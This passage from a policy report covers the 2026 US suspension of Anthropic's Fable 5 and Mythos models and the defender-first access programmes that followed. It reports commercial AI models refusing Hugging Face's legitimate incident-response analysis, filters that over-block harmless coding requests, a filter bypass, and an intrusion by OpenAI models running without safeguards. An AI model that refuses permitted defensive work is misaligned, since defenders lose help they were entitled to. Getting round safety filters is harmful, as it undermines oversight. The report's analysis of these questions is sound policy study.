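The government's case is weakest on what the trick made possible. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), an official told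 Axios that the government didn't see other models as the same risk because none exceeded the level of Mythos. That reason concerns the underlying model's capability, whereas Anthropic tested what the trick got the model to do.

Officials could reply that a trick with harmless results on one piece of code might be dangerous on another, and that nobody had checked this by June 12. This is a reasonable argument for a brief suspension while experts run tests, but it would have weakened with each week that the tests found nothing new.

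Some observers suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute.

### What did defenders lose?

The suspension left defenders with some of Anthropic's models. In its statement on the US government directive (2026), Anthropic said that its other models, including Opus 4.8, would stay available. Some of the earliest Glasswing partners also kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed that they still had it, according to Outlook Business. The European Union's cybersecurity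 agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would no longer get access.

| User | June 9 to 12 | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 with a stricter filter |
| US organisation that the government approved on June 26 | Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, if in Glasswing | Mythos Preview, if it kept access | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
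| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, if they kept access | Mythos Preview, if they kept access | Mythos 5 only after US approval |

Security teams outside Glasswing lost even less than the table implies. Opus 4.8 had already been answering the security questions that Fable 5's filters caught, so the suspension changed nothing for those questions. These teams lost only Fable 5's help with work that the filters let through, such as ordinary programming and requests to repair code. Moussouris considers this loop of finding, fixing and testing the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, but Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about three days.

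Defenders with access to Mythos had more reason to complain. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and learn what such models can do. She said the halt would shorten their time to prepare before attackers made full use of AI. She also warned an order against foreigners can split security teams, which often rely on foreign staff, and push people towards workarounds that are harder to monitor.

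Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security firm Sublime Security, was less alarmed about Mythos. He didn't think access to it necessarily needed restricting yet, but said later models might be able to do serious harm. He pointed to the large gap between understanding a flaw and carrying out a successful attack.

These were all opinions, given within days of the order. Nobody published a count of patches delayed by the suspension or traced an attack to it. Nobody measured a benefit either, such as a drop in attacks while Fable 5 was offline.

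The suspension was probably too short for an effect to show up. In 2026, the average system received a patch about 98 days after a flaw was confirmed. If a model had helped confirm a flaw on June 15, the average system would have received the patch in late September, and a delay of two or three weeks would be hard to detect by then.

Mozilla's figures give a rough estimate of the most a very active defender could have lost. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of Mozilla's fixes in April, so a company working at that pace would have fallen about 140 fixes behind if it had lost the model completely for two weeks. Few organisations find and fix flaws nearly that fast, and those that kept Mythos Preview lost only the improvement that Mythos 5 offered. A six-month hold could do much more harm, because the missing fixes would build up while attackers had time to catch up.

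The newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented tools that it said had reached parity. This is a seller's claim. The company must have started work on the tools well before June 12, so the suspension didn't cause their release and couldn't have slowed it.

Some security leaders worried more about the precedent than about the lost weeks. Alex Stamos, who led the open letter against the order, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that the government had established that American models "can't do defensive security research". Developers might then remove useful skills from their models to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic's changes at the end of June gave this fear some support.

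### How access came back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. His department had looked at "diversion risks", roughly the chance that the models would reach the wrong people (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and the government didn't publish it (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

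Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days. The government had cleared the model without cybersecurity filters before the one with them, which suggests that it trusted a list of known users more than filters. For those four days, US policy was to release to defenders first, with the government choosing the defenders. The government took a similar approach with OpenAI. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

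The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. CAISI, which is part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic did block the behaviour, but it also made the model less useful to defenders in the way she had described. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra refusals, so it's hard to judge how much defenders lost. They could still lose more from the filter than from the suspension, since it affects everyone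 who uses Fable 5 to repair code and has no end date.

Besides dangerous requests, Anthropic's filters deliberately block some that are probably safe, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A small bypass is therefore likely to let through only the probably safe requests, and Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's trick. By this account, the filter failed, as Sacks said, but nothing dangerous got through.

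To help settle such disputes, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different attack tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find the trick

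Amazon's trick would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on the last, because anyone might type those three words. The government was alarmed that the filter was so easy to get around, while Anthropic stressed how little the trick gave an attacker. With a common scale, both sides would at least be scoring the same things.

Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly when someone finds a significant bypass. These steps make another shutdown at 90 minutes' notice less likely. They may also make defenders wait longer for each new model if the tests take time.

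### An investigation that the models refused

The intruder at Hugging Face in July was a combination of OpenAI models under evaluation with their usual safeguards off. After noticing the break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI to help work out what the intruder had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team needed to put thousands of logged actions in order, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving a model many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

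The team switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log on the company's systems, so a self-hosted model might have been the better choice even if the commercial models had not refused.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident, and that open models let them work without asking permission. His business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

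Sacks, who had defended the June order, now said that safeguards had "impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones accept. The two positions are compatible if he wants filters that block only the most dangerous requests. But the June order had just led Anthropic to adopt a filter that blocks more requests. Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models it had tried, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 was one of them.

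### A way in for incident responders

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI (2026) also encouraged other defenders to apply. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes an earlier expansion of the programme that included several levels of trust and a version of GPT-5.4 built for defensive work.

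Yet Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, said after the incident that no frontier developer offered a verified way for incident responders to get past the safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports her view that security teams should keep a self-hosted model ready as a backup. Her complaint makes sense even though OpenAI's programme lets companies apply for such access in advance, because many won't think of applying until they have an intruder, and then they can't wait for approval. Anthropic's access tiers, opened in October, have the same limit unless Anthropic approves applicants very quickly.

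Developers could partly solve this by approving likely responders in advance, such as the firms companies call in after a break-in. A hospital would then get help from a firm that already had access, even if nobody at the hospital had heard of the programme.

### How much did the refusals matter?

In this incident, the commercial models' safeguards delayed Hugging Face's team but not the intruder. That supports the critics' claim that restrictions can hinder defenders rather than attackers. The delay was probably short, though Hugging Face didn't say how long it spent on the commercial models before giving up on them.

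However, the contrast between the two sides was partly accidental. The intruder had no safeguards because OpenAI had removed them for a test, so the case doesn't show that criminals can easily get around safeguards. A criminal using the same commercial models as the defenders would also have faced refusals, and could also have downloaded GLM-5.2.

The refusals did not leave Hugging Face without AI help, because it could use GLM-5.2 instead. But Hugging Face was lucky that the model had come out only about a month before, and that the company had the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice. A town council with the same problem would probably have had to do the work by hand or pay an outside firm.

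A ban on Chinese models would have made Hugging Face's position worse. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that it would have left the company with only the American models that had refused to help. He leaves out American open-weight models, which the company could also have run itself, though the best of these trailed the Chinese ones in 2026. He accepts that Chinese models might contain hidden weaknesses, which is one reason to check a model before an emergency.

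This substitute, GLM-5.2, also weakens the claim that safeguards keep dangerous capabilities contained. If anyone can download a model that reads attack logs and malicious code, a commercial model's refusal to do so protects very little. An attacker who wants this kind of analysis to reuse someone else's exploit can get help from GLM-5.2 too.

For harder tasks, the safeguards still withhold capabilities that open-weight models don't match. GLM-5.2 was good enough to sort through a log, but in AISI's tests it was far behind Mythos Preview on long attacks. Developers could relax their filters for work that open-weight models already do well, such as analysing logs, and keep them strict for long attacks and new exploits. They would have to revise which tasks they filter strictly each time a better open-weight model appeared.

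## Who is left out when chosen defenders get a model first?

Defender-first release is meant to satisfy both sides of the debate by giving some defenders a new model while most attackers wait, but most defenders have to wait too. In June 2026, as its defender-first programme, Project Glasswing, grew to about 200 members, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By that estimate, the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

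How much defenders without early access lose depends largely on where their weak points are. Anyone who uses Firefox gets the fixes Mozilla made with Mythos Preview, but a clinic with a custom-built booking system gets no such help for that system, because nobody with access to the model is examining it.

### Matching models to defenders

Before any model was as capable as Mythos Preview, researchers who favour differential access worked out how a developer could decide who should get one. They describe three approaches:

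- Promote access: anyone can use the model, and the developer may also pay or help defenders to adopt it. This suits weaker models, and those that open-weight models already match.
- Manage access: the developer checks who its users are, gives the most trusted ones more of the model's skills and monitors what they do.
- Deny by default: only a few carefully vetted defenders get the model. This suits a model that would give a poorly funded group the skills of a state, for example.

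To choose between them, the developer first rates the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, where 0 means no security skills, 4 means an expert's skills and 6 means those of a well-funded state. The researchers would use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at staying hidden and 5 at finding flaws counts as a 5. The higher the score, the stricter the approach should be.

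The developer then rates possible users on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much harm an attack on them would do to others. Maturity is how well they can keep the model out of the wrong hands and use it well.

| Defender | Criticality | Maturity | What the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of operating systems, cloud companies, large security firms | High | High | First access, with few safeguards |
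| Power and water utilities | High | Low | Early help, mostly through their suppliers and security firms |
| Independent researchers, universities | Low | High | Access to some of the model's skills, at lower priority |
| Small businesses and the general public | Low | Low | The ordinary model, with safeguards |

The researchers have good reason to care about maturity, because an attacker could steal a careless organisation's password and use the model. But careless organisations also tend to need the most help, and the researchers acknowledge that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

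There are too many independent researchers for a developer to oversee easily, so they would be among the first to lose access if misuse rose sharply. A developer that selects people by their track record will also miss those who don't have one yet, such as the students and hobbyists Saxe has in mind.

### The programmes in use

Glasswing began with a policy close to deny by default. Anthropic started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. They use Mythos Preview online, through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they don't need copies of the model's files.

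In April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 members. On June 2, after working for several weeks with the government, its partners and the security industry, Anthropic announced about 150. They came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

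Choosing members by the size of the possible harm makes sense when places are limited, but it makes a hospital that serves a single city less likely to be chosen, even if an attack would be disastrous for that city. Most of the roughly 195 countries probably had no member, although Anthropic says that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many other countries.

Outsiders can't easily check the selection. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic did not list the new members, and names nine that announced they had joined. Six of these, including Dragos and Tenable, sell security products. Such firms may be overrepresented among those that announced, since they can use membership to attract customers. The US government didn't publish its own list of approved organisations in June either. A company left out may therefore not know what it must change to get in.

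Other programmes let defenders apply.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June, chosen by Anthropic | Mythos models |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply | Security skills that the filters would otherwise block |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved customers who do advanced security work | Help with simulated attacks and with tools for testing defences |
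| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individual researchers | Help with reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Vetted defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity safeguards |

In early June, Anthropic said it would expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-level skills for specific defensive tasks. A week later, Anthropic still had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Security professionals could not apply for the three access tiers until October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. A security team that had to wait until October had therefore missed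 most of the lead that Mythos Preview could have given it over attackers with open-weight models.

The programme could help these teams more with later models if Anthropic gives approved users each new model at launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply to use the advanced skills of that model, which came out on November 9, and of others such as Opus 5.5.

OpenAI divides its users by the kind of work they do. In November, it gave a small group of Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to be better at security work and refuse fewer legitimate requests. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to give it to all Red customers within weeks. At the same time, the company let more organisations and individual researchers test its general model, GPT-6 Astra, through Daybreak Blue.

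Dividing users by task suits many defenders, because a team investigating a break-in seldom has to write a new exploit. It works less well for a team that has to sort hundreds of reported flaws, because that work can require exploits.

If several developers run access programmes, a defender rejected by one can apply to another. An attacker with a good cover story can do the same, unless the developers tell each other about suspicious applicants.

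### What did Anthropic pause in November?

Defenders outside these programmes depend on public models, and Anthropic is now holding back new ones until its misuse filters improve. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. This delayed some launches, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

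The pause doesn't affect models that are already on sale. Rojas lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as still available. He also counts Mythos 5.2 as a public model, but Anthropic offers it only to vetted security teams and life scientists, who keep access during the pause.

The pause has no fixed length and is separate from the delay to training. New public releases can resume when Anthropic considers its filters good enough.

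It is less clear whether vetted defenders will get new models in the meantime. The pause covers only general release, so it allows early access but doesn't guarantee it. The pause amounts to defender-first release if Glasswing's partners get the new models. Otherwise it is a total hold, and defenders gain only extra time to work with older models. At least one model probably went through a total hold, since Anthropic delayed even its own staff's full use of it while strengthening monitoring and controls.

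Better filters would shorten the wait for everyone outside the programmes. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Only some of that work concerns misuse filters, so the number is weak evidence of how soon better filters will be ready.

### Who benefits without having access?

A fix to widely used software can protect millions of people outside Glasswing, but it can't protect systems that only one organisation uses or correct settings that only their owner can change.

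| Weak point | Who has to fix it | Does an organisation without access benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | Its maker | Yes, once the update arrives |
| Server software from a Glasswing partner | Its maker, then every operator | Yes, once the operator installs the patch |
| An open-source library run by volunteers | Its maintainers, then everyone who uses it | Only if the maintainers have time to write a patch |
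| A custom-built booking system | The organisation or its contractor | No |
| An account without a two-step login | The organisation | No |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | Usually nobody | No |

The last three rows cover a large part of the problem for many operators. The paper on the three approaches examines five well-known attacks or attack campaigns on infrastructure. Configuration mistakes played a part in all five, and three involved no major software flaw. In 2021, for example, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, a large US fuel pipeline company, through remote access that didn't require a two-step login. No software patch would have prevented that. Five selected cases can't show how common such mistakes are, but they fit Saxe's view that defenders have much to gain from fixing ordinary neglect.

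Operators with this kind of problem may not lose much by being left out of Glasswing. An older model can also spot a missing two-step login, so the operator mainly needs somebody with the time to look and the authority to change the settings. But a better model could find flaws in custom-built software that a weaker one misses. Even there, code that nobody has ever checked probably contains plenty of flaws that a public model can find, and the clinic could start with those while it waits.

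Security firms can pass on some of the benefit to their customers. The researchers recommend giving these firms early access because one firm can protect hundreds of customers at once. Glasswing includes two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small company that already pays one of these firms may get better protection without using the model itself, but a town council that can't afford a security firm won't.

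Some organisations may even become less safe when a partner fixes its software. The patch gives attackers clues about the flaw, and Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Hospital equipment that runs an old version with the same flaw may get no patch. Giving the hospital the model wouldn't solve this, because the hospital usually can't change the equipment maker's software. It would have to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the network.

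### Which attackers do the excluded defenders face?

Criminals are the main threat to a town council, and most of them also have to wait for the public release. If they attack the council through old flaws and weak passwords, a new model would change little for either side. The council could therefore be better off if chosen defenders get the model first than if everyone gets it at once, particularly if the makers of its software use the time to fix flaws.

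Waiting for the model is worse for an organisation that a foreign state wants to spy on. If the state already has an equivalent model, the organisation has to defend itself with weaker tools, and delaying criminals' access does little to help.

Governments outside the richest countries are likely to be left out. The Chinese attackers whose servers Hunt.io found in June had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. A government can be an important target for spies without maintaining software that 100 million people depend on, so it may score poorly under Anthropic's selection rule. Even a foreign organisation that Anthropic chooses can lose access because of a US government decision. When Mythos 5 returned after the June suspension, it went first to a group of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners.

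A developer could partly correct this by considering who is likely to attack an applicant, as well as how many people an attack would affect. A foreign ministry or a group of exiled journalists would then rank higher than it would on size alone. But these applicants may be harder to vet, and a state that has already broken into their network could use the model through their account.

### How well do the limits hold?

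Outsiders have used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission, so vetting the partners wasn't enough to keep everybody else out. In June, US officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though the public evidence is thin.

How much such a leak matters depends on who gets in. A few curious outsiders can do far less damage than thousands of criminals could after a public release without safeguards, and Anthropic can cut the outsiders off once it notices them. But a capable spy service could use the model against many targets, and it would keep any exploits it had made even after losing access. A leak therefore weakens the case for delay much more if the main concern is states rather than ordinary criminals.

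Adding members makes a leak more likely. If each member has the same independent chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, then for *n* members

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p*, each member's chance of a leak, is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak is 22%. With 200, it is 63%. If 200,000 organisations had access, a leak would be practically certain. To keep the chance to 10%, each member's risk would have to be about one in two million. In reality, the risk differs a lot between members. A large software company probably protects its accounts better than a small firm, but it also attracts better attackers.

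A programme big enough for everyone Anthropic expects to need access has to limit what an intruder could do with any one account, because it can't depend on keeping every outsider out. In the researchers' example of a tiered system, users in the middle tier can get a proof of concept for a flaw but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. The developer can also watch for unusual use, such as a dentist's account suddenly being used to test a bank's servers.

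Anthropic also can't choose this many users by hand. It added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in the programme's first two months. At that pace, reaching 200,000 would take more than 200 years. Wider access therefore requires much faster checks, or filters good enough to allow the model's public release.

### How could developers leave out fewer defenders?

Larger tiers would be most useful to organisations that have capable staff but no special importance. Daybreak Blue already accepts individual researchers, and it helps approved incident responders with the kind of work that commercial models refused to do for Hugging Face. Lower prices also help small organisations that have to pay for access themselves. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

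Developers can also share the software they build around a model. In June, Anthropic began giving trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had made to help its partners search for flaws. It also sells Claude Security, which uses models that are already public to scan code and suggest patches. A team can set up such tools now and swap in a better model later, as Mozilla did.

For organisations that can't safely use a powerful model themselves, the researchers propose that the model's developer or a government use it on their behalf. For example, the developer or government could use the model to attack a water utility's systems in a controlled test, then tell the utility what it found. The utility would learn about mistakes in its own settings and custom software, which fixes to shared software don't correct, and it wouldn't have an account that someone could steal to access the model.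 The service would need the utility's permission and careful limits, because a test that crashes a pump could do as much harm as a real attack. The utility would also need someone to fix the problems the test found.

Volunteer maintainers need money more than access to the model. Anthropic committed $100 million in model credits to Glasswing, 25 times what it donated to open-source security organisations. If one engineer spent two weeks on each of the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November, the work would take 170 to 200 years and cost about $25 million to $30 million at $150,000 a year.

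That is probably too high, because the two weeks come from Anthropic's average time to a patch, which includes waiting as well as work, and some reports won't need a patch. Even so, it suggests that clearing most of the backlog could cost much less than the listed value of the credits. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, though, and few engineers know these projects well enough to start right away.

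Developers could also agree on a standard length for the head start. The researchers suggest giving major software makers 90 days with a new model to look for flaws in their own products. A fixed period would give these partners a reason to hurry, and everyone else would know when to have staff ready to install patches. But it would be risky to promise, because a developer's filters might not be good enough for public release after 90 days. The developer could instead promise access on that date only to approved defenders, and release the model to the public when the filters are ready.
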